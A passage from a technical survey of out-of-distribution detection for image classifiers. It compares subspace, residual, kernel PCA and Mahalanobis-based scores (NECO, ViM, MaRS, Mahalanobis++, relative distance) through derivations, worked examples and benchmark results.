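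More importantly, the theorem covers only the mean. In the network of width 3, two OOD inputs at (3, 0, 1) and (−3, 0, 1) have the mean (0, 0, 1), which is perpendicular to both class means and scores zero, but each input scores 0.95. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe the property as implying that OOD activations concentrate near the origin after projection, which requires each vector, not just the mean, to be nearly perpendicular to the subspace. Ben Ammar and colleagues acknowledge the gap and support the stronger claim with plots in which the OOD points cluster near the origin. *BootOOD* (2025) criticises NECO and similar methods for assuming such a strong separation by angle, and instead separates inputs by the length of their activation vectors.

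NECO's results depend on two other choices. Ben Ammar and colleagues picked the best *k* separately for each OOD collection, which someone using the detector could not do. With the same ResNet-18, for example, they used 130 for CIFAR-100 and 250 for SVHN. They also multiplied the ratio by the largest logit. On a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the average AUROC was 94.1% for the product, 93.0% for the largest logit alone and 91.5% for the ratio alone, so much of the product's performance came from the logit. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, the product beat the softmax baseline by 11 points on SVHN but was 5 points worse on CIFAR-10. ViM showed the same pattern of gains on far OOD inputs and losses on near ones.

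### A density for all the directions

The residual scores leave out how unusual an input is inside the principal subspace. Probabilistic PCA, which made likelihoods at different *k* comparable, covers both parts. Tipping and Bishop, in *Probabilistic principal component analysis*, derive it from a model in which an activation vector arises as

$$h = \bar h + Az + \varepsilon$$

where *z* contains *k* independent standard Gaussian values, *A* is a *d* × *k* matrix, and ε is Gaussian noise with the same variance σ² in every direction. The density follows in four steps:

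1. The covariance matrix of *h* is $AA^{\top} + \sigma^2 I$. It has *k* adjustable variances, and the variance in all the other directions is σ².
2. The likelihood of the training data is highest when the *k* adjustable directions are the first *k* principal components and their variances are $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_k$.
3. The discarded directions then contribute $\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(d-k)\log\sigma^2 + \tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\right]$ to the average negative log-likelihood. Setting the derivative with respect to σ² to zero gives $\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{d-k}\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i$, the average discarded variance.
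4. Inserting these variances into the Gaussian formula gives

$$-2\log p(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{t_i^2}{\lambda_i} + \frac{\lVert r\rVert^2}{\sigma^2} + \left[\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\lambda_i + (d-k)\log\sigma^2 + d\log 2\pi\right]$$

The first term is the squared Mahalanobis distance inside the subspace, and the second is the squared residual divided by the average discarded variance. The bracket measures the volume over which the density spreads. It is the same for every input, so it affects the ranking only when a detector compares several densities, such as one per class.

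For ordinary inputs, the first term averages *k* and the second averages *d* − *k*. With *k* = 29 and *d* = 512, the second term contributes 483 of the expected total of 512, even if the discarded directions hold less than 1% of the variance.

Most of the scores above use only part of this formula. A detector that works on *k* components alone uses the first term. A detector that uses only the residual length uses the second, as does *SubspaceAD* (2026), which derives its score from this model and detects anomalies in image patches from only a few normal images. ViM keeps the residual and replaces the first term with the logits. NECO compares the lengths of the two parts without dividing either by its variance, and NuSA makes the same comparison using directions from the weights.

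In *Fully Convolutional Open Set Segmentation*, Oliveira, Silva and colleagues (2020) used a likelihood from probabilistic PCA to find unfamiliar types of land cover in aerial photographs. They joined each pixel's activations from several layers and fitted one model per known class. To test the method, they withheld one class at a time as the unknown. On photographs of the German town of Vaihingen, the likelihood had an average AUROC of 82% with a Wide-ResNet, compared with 68% for softmax confidence. With a ResNet-50, both scored 69%.

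### Weighting the discarded directions separately

Probabilistic PCA gives all discarded directions the same variance, although their real variances can differ greatly. Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026), in *MaRS*, weight them separately. Their detector computes the covariance matrix $\Sigma_r$ of the training images' residuals and scores a new input by

$$\text{MaRS}(h) = r^{\top}\Sigma_r^{-1}r$$

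The residuals come from an autoencoder, a small network trained to compress an activation vector to 128 numbers and then reconstruct it. If they came from PCA instead, $\Sigma_r$ would have the eigenvalues $\lambda_{k+1},\dots,\lambda_d$, and its other eigenvalues would be zero. With the pseudoinverse, the score would be the sum of $t_i^2/\lambda_i$ over the discarded components, which is the partial distance that Kamoi and Kobayashi tested.

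Di Salvo and colleagues ran five tests on medical images: three on MIDOG tumour images, one on chest X-rays and one on skin lesions. The length of the autoencoder's residual gave an average AUROC of 81.6%, and MaRS, which weights that residual by variance, gave 86.0%. The length of an ordinary PCA residual reached 85.0%, and a Mahalanobis distance on rescaled activations reached 85.3%. Weighting by variance therefore added 4.4 points to a weak autoencoder baseline, but the result was about one point better than the best alternatives.

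### One example, ten scores

The network of width 3 shows how the scores differ. Suppose its final layer has the weight vectors (1, 0.5, 0) and (−1, 0.5, 0) and no offsets. The first entry then determines the class, the second raises both logits equally, and the third has no effect. The first column of numbers below is for an ordinary input. The other two are for inputs that deviate by five standard deviations, one along the third axis and one along the second. All scores that need a *k* use *k* = 1, and MaRS uses the PCA residual.

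| Score | Ordinary (3, 0.5, 0.1) | Unusual (3, 0.1, 0.5) | Unusual (3, 2.5, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance, first component | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Residual length | 0.51 | 0.51 | 2.50 |
| ViM | 44% | 49% | 100% |
| NECO, without the logit | 0.986 | 0.986 | 0.768 |
| NuSA | 0.999 | 0.986 | 1.000 |
| Cosine similarity, insignificant part | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.99 |
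| Probabilistic PCA, −log *p* | 3.3 | 3.3 | 26.4 |
| MaRS | 2 | 25 | 26 |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance, all components | 3 | 26 | 27 |

For the vector (3, 0.1, 0.5), the residual is (0.1, 0.5), with length √(0.01 + 0.25) = 0.51. Every training image has a residual of the same length, and the average of the training images' largest logits is 3, so α = 3/0.51 = 5.9 and the virtual logit is 3. The real logits are 3.05 and −2.95, which gives the extra class a probability of 49%. That probability is within the normal range, because the ordinary vector (3, −0.5, 0.1) gets 56%.

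The average discarded variance is (0.25 + 0.01)/2 = 0.13, so the residual term of probabilistic PCA is 0.26/0.13 = 2, which is its expected value. MaRS divides each squared deviation by the variance along that direction, which gives 0.01/0.25 + 0.25/0.01 ≈ 25.

The residual length, ViM, NECO and probabilistic PCA miss the first unusual input because they treat the two discarded directions alike. NuSA detects it because the third axis happens to be the null space, but misses the second input because that input's deviation affects the logits. The cosine similarity also misses the second input, because that input's insignificant part is much longer than usual but points in almost the usual direction.

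### Are the small variances only noise?

MaRS and the full Mahalanobis distance find both unusual inputs because they divide by a variance of 0.01. A real detector has to estimate such variances, though, and a small error in a tiny variance can dominate the score. Di Salvo and colleagues' skin-lesion test had 1,535 training images and activation vectors of width 384, so random-matrix theory predicts that some estimated variances will be only a quarter of their true size. MaRS had the best AUROC of the nine methods in that test, but it was only 59.2%.

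The objection is weaker when there is plenty of data, since the relative error in an estimated variance depends on the number of training vectors and not on the size of the variance. Small variances can also be "noise" in the sense that the variation is unrelated to what an ordinary image shows. Such noise does not prevent detection, because if ordinary inputs stay within a narrow band, an input outside it is unusual whatever causes the variation within the band.

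Held-out data can distinguish estimation error from a real signal. In one MIDOG test, Di Salvo and colleagues found the principal directions of the residuals on training images. Along each direction, they divided the average squared residual of OOD images by that of ordinary test images. This ratio does not use the training variance, so underestimating that variance cannot inflate it. The average ratio was 1.64 times as large in the low-variance directions as in the high-variance ones, so the signal was real. However, the OOD images came from an unrelated kind of cell sample and were easy to detect even with the plain residual.

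Di Salvo and colleagues also suggest that using residuals makes a detector less vulnerable to poor covariance estimates. They report that MaRS lost less accuracy than the Mahalanobis distance on activations when they moved to a network twice as wide. Better estimation does not obviously explain this difference, because both methods invert a covariance matrix of the same size.

Pooling the small variances is a more direct remedy. Probabilistic PCA replaces hundreds of them with their average, which it can estimate accurately even from few images, but this averaging causes it to miss the input shown in the table. Shrinkage is a compromise between pooling the variances and estimating each one separately.

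A different objection is that components shouldn't be chosen by variance at all. *Gaussian Image Anomaly Detection with Greedy Eigencomponent Selection* (2023) compared keeping the components with the most variance, keeping those with the least, and adding one component at a time according to how much it improved the AUROC. The third method did better with 30 to 40 components than the other two did at their best, and for some products it needed fewer than ten. The useful components were evidently spread across the spectrum, but finding them this way requires examples of the anomalies.

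## Choosing between one subspace, one per class, and a curved one

A detector can fit one principal subspace to all the training images, a separate subspace to each class, or a curved surface. Separate subspaces fit more tightly, but each fit uses fewer images. The best choice also depends on whether the detector scores the part of the activation vector that the projection keeps or the part it removes.

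### Two classes that vary in different directions

For example, a network of width 3 might have two equally common classes. Class A has a mean of (1, 0, 0) and a variance of 4 along the second axis. Class B has a mean of (−1, 0, 0) and a variance of 4 along the third. Each class has a variance of 0.01 along the other two axes. Pooling the classes gives variances of 1.01, 2.005 and 2.005 along the three axes.

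A new input has the activation vector (1, 0, 2). Its first entry is normal only for class A, and its third entry is normal only for class B. These are the results with different models:

- A shared subspace with *k* = 3 holds all the variation in both classes, but it fills the whole space, so the residual is always zero.
- A shared subspace with *k* = 2 keeps the second and third axes. The residual length is then 1 for the new input and about 1 for every ordinary input.
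- A Mahalanobis distance with a shared within-class covariance matrix puts the new input only 1.4 standard deviations from the mean of class A.
- A separate subspace for class A with *k* = 1 leaves the residual (0, 0, 2). Its length is 2, compared with a typical 0.14 for class A.

Only the separate subspace reveals the problem, but the detector has to know which class's subspace to use. If it uses the class the network predicts, misclassifications cause false alarms. For example, an ordinary class B image at (−1, 0, 2) that the network labels as A has a residual of length 2.8. This may be useful to someone who also wants warnings about misclassified images. Taking the smallest residual over all classes avoids the false alarm, but it requires a projection for every class and gives an OOD input more chances to lie near one of the subspaces.

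Separate subspaces also need enough images per class. CIFAR-100 has 500 per class and 50,000 in total. By the earlier inflation formula, estimating a 200-dimensional covariance matrix from 500 vectors makes squared Mahalanobis distances about 67% too large for new ordinary inputs, compared with 0.4% when using all 50,000. With only five images in a class, a subspace with *k* = 4 passes through all five, so their residuals are zero and can't be used to estimate how far a new image of that class will lie from the subspace.

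### Kernel PCA fits a flat subspace after a curved mapping

Flat subspaces fit curved data poorly. Suppose ordinary vectors lie on a circle and an unusual one lies at its centre. PCA needs both dimensions to represent the circle, so the residual is zero for every vector in the plane and can't be used to detect the unusual one.

But we can first map each point (*x*, *y*) to (*x*², *y*², √2·*xy*). The ordinary points lie on the circle *x*² + *y*² = 1, so their mapped points lie in a plane. The unusual point, at the centre, maps to (0, 0, 0), which is 0.71 from that plane. PCA with *k* = 2 in the new space gives a reconstruction error of 0 for every ordinary point and 0.71 for the unusual one.

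Kernel PCA works this way for any mapping Φ:

1. Map every training vector *h* to Φ(*h*).
2. Find the mean and the first *k* principal components of the mapped vectors.
3. Map a new vector and use its reconstruction error in the mapped space as the anomaly score.

A kernel is a function that computes the inner product of two mapped vectors directly from the original vectors. For the circle, the kernel is the square of the ordinary inner product. Classic kernel PCA computes the kernel for every pair of training vectors. For ImageNet, this would produce a table of 1.6 trillion numbers, or 6.6 terabytes at four bytes each.

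### Two kernels and an affordable approximation

In a 2024 paper, Fang and colleagues took their kernels from the nearest-neighbour detector of Sun and colleagues, which rescales activation vectors to length one and then measures distances. The cosine kernel reproduces the rescaling, and the Gaussian kernel turns distances into similarities:

$$\kappa_{\cos}(a,b)=\frac{a^{\top}b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert},\qquad \kappa_{\text{Gauss}}(a,b)=e^{-\gamma\lVert a-b\rVert^2}$$

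The cosine kernel maps *h* to *h*/‖*h*‖. The cosine-Gaussian kernel applies the Gaussian kernel to these rescaled vectors, with γ controlling how quickly similarity falls with distance.

The exact mapping for the Gaussian kernel has infinitely many dimensions, but random Fourier features approximate it with *M* numbers. The detector draws *M* random vectors $\omega_i$ whose entries are Gaussian with variance 2γ, and *M* random angles $u_i$ between 0 and 2π. It then computes

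$$\phi_i(a)=\sqrt{2/M}\,\cos(\omega_i^{\top}a+u_i)$$

These features approximate the kernel because twice the product of two cosines equals the cosine of the difference of their angles plus the cosine of their sum. When the features of two vectors *a* and *b* are multiplied, the sum contains the random angle, so its cosine averages to zero. The difference is $\omega_i^{\top}(a-b)$, whose cosine averages to exactly $e^{-\gamma\lVert a-b\rVert^2}$. For ImageNet, Fang and colleagues used *M* = 4,096, which gives a typical error of at most 0.016 in each kernel value. PCA then needs only a 4,096 × 4,096 covariance matrix, however many training images there are.

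The extended 2025 paper by Fang and colleagues adds the Nyström approximation, which describes each vector by its similarity to a set of training vectors called landmarks. They chose the 2,048 training images with the lowest energy, meaning those on which the network was least confident. They reason that such images lie near the edge of the ordinary data, where randomly chosen landmarks would leave gaps.

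### Vector length was the main problem

The tests used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and four OOD collections: iNaturalist, Textures, and the scene collections SUN and Places. These are the averages in percent:

| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error, plain PCA | 57.5 | 84.4 |
| Gaussian kernel, random features | 50.6 | 94.9 |
| Cosine kernel | 83.9 | 58.4 |
| Cosine-Gaussian, random features | 87.5 | 48.6 |
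| Cosine-Gaussian, low-confidence landmarks | 91.0 | 38.2 |
| Nearest neighbours | 85.0 | 54.0 |
| Energy | 86.2 | 58.4 |

Plain PCA detected Textures fairly well, at 87.8%, but was close to or below chance on the other three collections. Fang and colleagues attribute the poor results to vector length. OOD vectors had noticeably different lengths from ordinary ones, so subtracting the ordinary mean moved them to misleading positions.

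Length also affects the residual directly. Ignoring the mean, an ordinary vector of length 10 with a tenth of its length outside the subspace has a residual of 1. An OOD vector of length 4 with a fifth of its length outside has a residual of only 0.8, so it looks more ordinary. After both are rescaled to unit length, the residuals are 0.1 and 0.2, and the OOD vector correctly has the larger one.

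This rescaling raised the AUROC by 26 points, which was most of the improvement, and the Gaussian kernel added less than four more. Landmarks chosen at random gave 87.2%, about the same as random features, so the kind of approximation mattered little. Choosing the least confident images as landmarks produced the final gain, while choosing the most confident ones lowered the AUROC to 83.8%.

The method was less successful on a vision transformer. With low-confidence landmarks, its AUROC was 88.9%, slightly better than the softmax baseline's 87.1% but below the Mahalanobis distance's 90.7%. The method also requires tuning γ. If γ is too large, the mapped vectors are all nearly perpendicular to each other, and PCA can't find a low-dimensional subspace that fits them. If it is too small, the result is close to that of ordinary PCA. The landmark version was more sensitive to γ than the random-feature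 version, and it worked best when the subspace kept over 99% of the variance.

Kernel PCA is fast and uses little memory. Scoring one activation vector took 0.46 milliseconds with random features and 0.21 with landmarks, compared with 15.6 for nearest neighbours. Storage was 93 and 83 MiB, compared with about 20 GiB. These figures overstate kernel PCA's advantage, because the nearest-neighbour detector needs only about 1% of its training vectors. The 2024 paper lists only 0.09 milliseconds and 29 MiB for the same random features, probably because its figures leave out part of the mapping.

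### Twenty-two scores on four datasets

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared shared and per-class subspaces much more widely in their benchmark, first posted in November 2025 and revised in 2026. They trained or obtained 280 VGG-13 convolutional networks and 40 fine-tuned vision transformers. The training data were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 groups, and the 200-class TinyImageNet. They tested 22 scores, half computed from the logits or probabilities and half from the activation vector.

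Their main measure, AUGRC, is the share of inputs that a system would wrongly accept, averaged over all thresholds, with OOD inputs counted as errors. Lower is better. They used rank tests to find the scores that were statistically indistinguishable from the best.

Before computing a score, they could replace the activation vector with its projection onto a subspace. The shared version uses one subspace for all classes, and the predicted-class version uses the subspace and mean of whichever class the network predicts. These were the clearest effects:

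| Subspace | VGG-13 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | Three scores based on angles, class boundaries or neighbours improved in 70–80% of comparisons | Scores based on logits or probabilities improved slightly, in 66–88% of comparisons |
| Predicted class | Reconstruction error improved in 32 of 32 comparisons, but the angle score got significantly worse | Reconstruction error improved in 26 of 32 comparisons, and a gradient score in 25 of 32 |

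The two-class example suggests why the predicted-class projection can help one score and harm another. The projection moves (1, 0, 2) to (1, 0, 0), the mean of class A. Any score computed from the projected vector is therefore the score of a perfect class A input, while the reconstruction error measures the 2 units that the projection removed.

A large improvement did not always make a score competitive. With the predicted-class projection, the reconstruction error appeared in three top groups on transformers, up from one, and the gradient score in four, up from one. The neighbour score on VGG-13 improved but dropped out of some top groups because projection improved competing scores more.

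### Different scores win at different distances

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier divided the OOD collections into near, mid and far groups according to their distance from the training data in the activations of a CLIP model. The groups are relative to the training data, so SVHN is mid for the CIFAR networks and far for TinyImageNet. Several of the winning scores are new here:

- CTM is the cosine similarity between the activation vector and the closest class's weight vector.
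- fDBD is the average distance to the boundaries between the predicted class and the others, divided by the distance from the training mean.
- NNGuide multiplies the energy score by the similarity to confident training images nearby.
- pNML estimates how much the prediction could change if we retrained the final layer on the new input with each possible label.

| Shift | VGG-13 | Vision transformer |
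|---|---|---|
| Near | Energy, largest logit, often NNGuide | No consistent winner |
| Mid | CTM, fDBD, energy | Kernel PCA error on three of four datasets |
| Far | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | pNML, residual length, ViM |

Combining the mid and far groups would hide some of this. For transformers trained on CIFAR-100, eight methods tied for best when there was a single far group. With the three-way split, kernel PCA error was best for the mid group, while residual length and ViM were best for the far group.

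Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute the change from logit-based to angle-based scores on VGG-13 to vector length. Energy and the largest logit grow with the length of the activation vector, so an unusually long OOD vector can get a high confidence score. CTM does not depend on length, and fDBD largely cancels it out. This explanation is exploratory, as are their other explanations of why particular scores perform best.

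The kernel PCA result is independent evidence for Fang and colleagues' method, because the benchmark used low-confidence landmarks but no OOD data for tuning. However, kernel PCA was not among the best methods on VGG-13.

### Predicting good detectors from neural collapse

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also measured neural collapse in each network with eight numbers, which cover the lengths and angles of the class means and of the final layer's weights, the scatter within classes, and the alignment between means and weights. The VGG-13 networks were much closer to collapse than the transformers. Converting the published alignment values to cosine similarities gives 0.94 to 0.98 for VGG-13 and 0.37 to 0.57 for the transformers.

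Networks with similar collapse measurements tended to have similar detector rankings. Across pairs of networks, the correlation between the difference in collapse measurements and the difference in detector rankings was 0.37 to 0.63 for the three ways of training VGG-13, and 0.70 for the transformers. All four correlations remained significant after controlling for accuracy on ordinary data, and three remained significant after also controlling for the training dataset.

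They then tested whether the measurements could select detectors for a new network. For each score, they trained a logistic regression on the VGG-13 results to predict whether the score would be in the top group, then applied these models to 56 ResNet-18 networks. Each network received one shortlist of about eight scores. The table shows how far the best score on the list fell short of the best of all 22, in AUGRC:

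| Shift | Predicted shortlist | Random shortlist of the same size | Always CTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.93 | 1.46 | 2.08 |
| Mid | 0.88 | 1.38 | 3.56 |
| Far | 0.50 | 1.43 | 2.57 |

The paper emphasises the reduction of 55% to 80% compared with always using CTM, the strongest single score. But much of that reduction comes from having eight attempts instead of one. Compared with a random shortlist, the reduction is 36% for near and mid OOD inputs and 65% for far ones. A user would still have to choose among the eight scores, which the experiment does using the OOD test results.

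The prediction did not transfer well beyond convolutional networks trained in similar ways. On fine-tuned transformers and 47 ImageNet models, the shortlists were about as good as random ones. On networks trained without labels, they failed for far-OOD inputs. Training the predictor on transformers from other datasets did not fix the problem for transformers.

### A rule for choosing

The findings suggest a provisional rule. Its parts have different levels of support, and the complete rule is untested.

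| Situation | Choice | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than about ten images per class for each direction kept | Shared subspace | The inflation formula gives an error of about 11% at this point, but the cutoff is a matter of judgement. |
| More classes than activation entries | Per-class subspaces or kernel PCA, if scoring the residual | The class means can fill the whole space, which leaves a shared subspace no residual. |
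| Enough images per class, scoring the residual | Predicted-class subspace | Tested on VGG-13 and transformers with 10 to 200 classes and at least 500 images per class. |
| Strong collapse, scoring the projected vector | Shared subspace | Tested on VGG-13 for angle, boundary and neighbour scores. The role of collapse is exploratory. |
| Weak collapse | Predicted-class reconstruction error or kernel PCA | Exploratory, and based mainly on fine-tuned transformers. |

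The ten-image cutoff matters most for Mahalanobis distances. A plain residual may need fewer images because computing it doesn't require dividing by estimated variances. Class count matters partly because spreading the same images over more classes leaves fewer in each to meet the cutoff.

The advice about collapse is the least certain. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suggest that a shared subspace is enough for nearly collapsed networks, while fine-tuned transformers retain variation from pretraining that per-class subspaces are better at removing. But their VGG-13 networks and transformers differ in architecture and pretraining as well as in collapse, so we can't tell which difference is responsible. To find out, they propose training networks that differ only in their degree of collapse.

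## Why the same distance works on one network and fails on another

The Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean can work well on one network and badly on another that classifies images better. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, compared two transformers on NINCO, a collection of OOD photographs checked to contain none of ImageNet's classes. The detector's FPR95 was 31.3% with a ViT that classified 84.5% of ImageNet images correctly, and 58.2% with a SwinV2 that classified 87.1% correctly. Much of the difference comes from the lengths of the activation vectors.

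### How length distorts the distance

If the vectors of a class followed a Gaussian in hundreds of dimensions, nearly all would have about the same length, because random deviations in so many directions average out. In the SwinV2, lengths varied far more, both between classes and within them.

This matters because a longer vector usually deviates more in every direction. For example, activation vectors might have 101 entries, where the first is *r* and each of the other 100 is random with mean 0 and standard deviation *r*/10, so *r* changes a vector's length but not its direction. If half of the ordinary vectors have *r* = 5 and half have *r* = 15, the first entry has a mean of 10 and a variance of 25. The other entries have a variance of 0.25 in short vectors and 2.25 in long ones, and the detector uses the average, 1.25.

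Suppose that OOD vectors scatter twice as widely around the first axis, with a standard deviation of *r*/5. These are the average squared distances from the mean:

| Vector | First entry | Other 100 entries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, *r* = 5 | 1 | 20 | 21 |
| Ordinary, *r* = 15 | 1 | 180 | 181 |
| OOD, *r* = 5 | 1 | 80 | 81 |
| OOD, *r* = 15 | 1 | 720 | 721 |
| All zeros | 4 | 0 | 4 |

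A threshold that accepts 95% of the ordinary vectors has to accept most of the long ones, so it must be above 200. Nearly every short OOD vector then passes, because the long vectors have made the shared variance five times too large for the short ones. The zero vector, which resembles nothing in the training data, gets the lowest score.

Dividing each vector by its own length removes *r*. If we then refit the mean and covariance matrix, ordinary vectors average about 101 and OOD vectors about 270, whatever their original lengths.

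Müller and Hein found the same effect in the SwinV2 by rescaling the activation vectors of the NINCO images but not those of the ordinary images. The detector caught every OOD image when they doubled the vectors' length, but accepted every one when they halved it or shrank the vectors to zero.

The effect also explains some failures on very simple images. Plain colours and similar synthetic pictures often produce small activations, and therefore short vectors. Across 17 tests with such images, the detector had an FPR95 of at least 10% in five tests with a ConvNeXtV2, ten with a SwinV2 and 14 with a CLIP transformer. Dividing each vector by its length brought the FPR95 below 10% in every test on all three networks. But a short vector is not a reliable sign of an OOD input, because the OOD photographs in NINCO often had longer vectors than ImageNet photographs.

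### Dividing by length

Mahalanobis++ divides every activation vector by its length before estimating the class means and covariance matrix, and rescales each new input's activation vector the same way. The rescaled vectors lie on a sphere, so they cannot be exactly Gaussian, but Müller and Hein give three kinds of evidence that the Gaussian model fits them better than it fits the original vectors.

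First, they plotted the quantiles of the vectors' deviations from their class means against those of a bell curve. In most networks, large deviations were much more common in the original vectors than in a bell curve, and rescaling the vectors brought the deviations closer to the curve.

The second measure is the squared relative difference between each class's variance and the shared variance, averaged over random directions and all classes. Rescaling lowered it from 0.26 to 0.12 for the SwinV2. The square roots give a typical difference of about 51% before rescaling and 35% after.

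Third, false alarms became less concentrated in particular classes. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images, the rejected images came from 634 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes before rescaling and 728 after. Random rejections would come from roughly 900 classes, so the shared covariance matrix still fits some classes badly.

The main test covered 44 ImageNet networks and five OOD collections: NINCO, iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O and SSB-Hard, whose classes closely resemble those of ImageNet. These are average FPR95 values in percent:

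| Network | Original vectors | Divided by length |
|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 41.6 | 26.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 27.8 | 18.8 |
| DeiT3-B | 39.8 | 32.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 49.5 | 52.0 |
| ViT-B, "augreg" | 25.7 | 28.3 |
| ViT-B, "augreg2" | 54.2 | 38.2 |
| Average of all 44 | 42.5 | 34.9 |

Rescaling helped 41 of the 44 networks. Two of the three exceptions are transformers trained with augreg, a tuned mixture of data augmentation and regularisation. Their vectors already had similar lengths and nearly Gaussian deviations, so rescaling had little to correct.

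Fine-tuning alone can determine whether the detector works. The networks in the two ViT-B rows have the same architecture and started from the same pretrained weights, but their fine-tuning used different learning rates and augmentations. The augreg2 version classifies slightly better, but its vector lengths vary widely and its FPR95 was more than twice as high before rescaling.

Rescaling can have opposite effects even on networks with the same architecture. It slightly worsened detection with the ResNet-50 in the table, but it lowered the FPR95 from 83.9% to 45.1% with the ResNet-50 weights that *MahaVar* tests.

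### Subtracting what all classes share

Rescaling leaves another problem untouched: directions that carry no sign of an unusual input still add noise to the distance. The relative Mahalanobis distance, which Jie Ren and colleagues proposed in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, removes many of them. It fits one more Gaussian to all the training vectors, ignoring their classes, and subtracts the squared distance under that Gaussian:

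$$D_{\text{rel}}^2(h) = \min_c D_c^2(h) - D_0^2(h)$$

To see what cancels, choose axes along which the within-class and between-class covariance matrices are both diagonal. Such axes exist whenever the within-class matrix has an inverse, though they may not be perpendicular. Along axis *i*, let $w_i$ be the within-class variance and $b_i$ the between-class variance. Let $t_i$ be the new input's offset from the overall mean, and $m_{c,i}$ that of the mean of class *c*. The total variance is $w_i + b_i$, so

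$$D_c^2 - D_0^2 = \sum_i\left[\frac{(t_i-m_{c,i})^2}{w_i} - \frac{t_i^2}{w_i+b_i}\right]$$

If the class means do not differ along an axis, then $b_i$ and every $m_{c,i}$ are zero, so both fractions equal $t_i^2/w_i$ and cancel, however large $t_i$ is. If the class means differ by much more than the scatter within classes, the second fraction is small and most of the ordinary distance remains.

With *C* classes, at most *C* − 1 axes can have between-class variance, so the relative distance in a ten-class network depends on at most nine directions, whatever the network's width. This reduces the dimension without requiring a choice of *k*, but the relative distance cannot detect deviations in the other directions. In the earlier three-class example with a within-class variance of 0.01, the input (5, 2, 2) was 17.4 standard deviations from the overall mean. Its squared distance is 300 from the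 nearest class mean and about 302 from the overall mean, so its relative score is −2, the same as for an input at that class mean.

Ren and colleagues demonstrated the benefit of the relative distance with simulated vectors of 1,024 entries. Two ordinary classes differed only in the first entry, with means of −1 and 1 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The OOD vectors had means of −3 and 3 in that entry and otherwise followed the same distribution. The Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 83%, close to what the dilution formula from the section on choosing *k* predicts, while the relative distance reached 100%.

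A Wide-ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 behaved similarly when CIFAR-10 was the near-OOD dataset. OOD images had clearly larger deviations in the 120 directions with the most within-class variance, but not in the rest. The relative distance raised the AUROC from 75.0% to 81.1%. Keeping only the *k* leading directions gave at most 79.7%, at *k* = 76, and Ren and colleagues had to use the test results to find that value.

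The relative distance helped more on pretrained networks that had not been fine-tuned. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, it raised the AUROC from 67.2% to 79.9% for a vision transformer and from 71.4% to 81.8% for CLIP. After fine-tuning, the transformer reached 94.4% with the ordinary distance and 93.1% with the relative one, apparently because fine-tuning had already suppressed much of the variation that the subtraction removes.

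More training can make the ordinary distance worse at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. In a network that classified bacterial DNA, the ordinary distance's AUROC fell from 66.2% to 53.1% late in training, even as test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%. The relative distance's AUROC rose along with accuracy and ended at 69.0%.

### Signals at both ends of the spectrum

Janiak and colleagues tested these distances on 22 public transformer checkpoints, including versions of ViT, DeiT3, BEiTv2, EVA02, CLIP, MAE and DINOv2. They used ImageNet as the ordinary data and the same five OOD collections as Müller and Hein. Some of the networks were trained only on ImageNet-1K, some on the larger ImageNet-21K, and others on captioned or unlabelled images.

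The average FPR95 of the ordinary distance ranged from 25.3% for a large ViT to 56.5% for an EVA02 not fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. Networks more than ten points more accurate than others were often no better at detection. The relative distance helped most for networks without that fine-tuning, such as a ViT trained on ImageNet-21K, where it lowered the FPR95 from 53.2% to 39.8%. For DINOv2, it raised the FPR95 from 33.8% to 41.4%.

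To find which directions matter for detection, Janiak and colleagues ordered them by within-class variance and recomputed the FPR95 with only the first *K*, then with only the last *K*. Some networks came close to their best result with a few leading directions, while others needed most of them. The ViT trained on ImageNet-21K did best with mostly low-variance directions, the reverse of the CIFAR-100 network above.

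A plausible explanation is that pretraining on 21,000 classes leaves a lot of variation within each ImageNet-1K class that is unrelated to whether an image is OOD, so the leading directions add mostly noise. In the CIFAR-100 network, the leading directions helped separate near-OOD images, and the other directions diluted this effect. The relative distance improved detection in both networks, perhaps because it selects directions by how much the classes differ along them rather than by their rank in the spectrum.

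The average difference along each direction did not predict the FPR95 well either. A BEiTv2 tuned on ImageNet-1K separated ordinary from OOD images more strongly along many directions than its ImageNet-21K counterpart, yet detected them no better. Detection also depends on how much the scores of ordinary inputs vary. For a deviation δ from the mean, the squared distance is

$$D^2 = \lVert\delta\rVert^2 \sum_i\frac{p_i}{\lambda_i}$$

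where $p_i$ is the share of the squared length that lies along direction *i*. Ordinary inputs can therefore get very different scores because their deviations differ in length, in direction, or in both. Janiak and colleagues found that the two effects usually offset each other in part. They confirmed by experiment that rotating the deviations changes only the second factor, but this checks the algebra and does not show that the variation in scores causes poor detection.

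### A predictor from the ordinary data

Janiak and colleagues then looked for a way to predict the FPR95 without OOD data, and settled on the product *m*|*s*|. *m* is the local intrinsic dimension, which they estimate from 50 nearest neighbours and average over the data. *s* is the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the within-class eigenvalues, in order of rank. If 768 eigenvalues fall by a constant factor at each step from 10 to 0.001, their natural logarithm drops by 9.21 over 767 steps, so |*s*| is 0.012. With *m* = 20, the product is 0.24.

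Networks with a lower product tended to have a lower FPR95 with both the ordinary distance and its variants. Janiak and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which activations that vary in few ways locally need more compact classes. That interpretation suggests a balance between the two factors, but it does not explain why a lower product should be better.

The slope also depends on the network's width. The same fall from 10 to 0.001 over 1,024 eigenvalues gives a slope of 0.009, so the product drops by a quarter even though the range of variances is unchanged. Large transformers are usually wider than base-sized ones, and several were among the best networks for detection, so part of the correlation may reflect network size.

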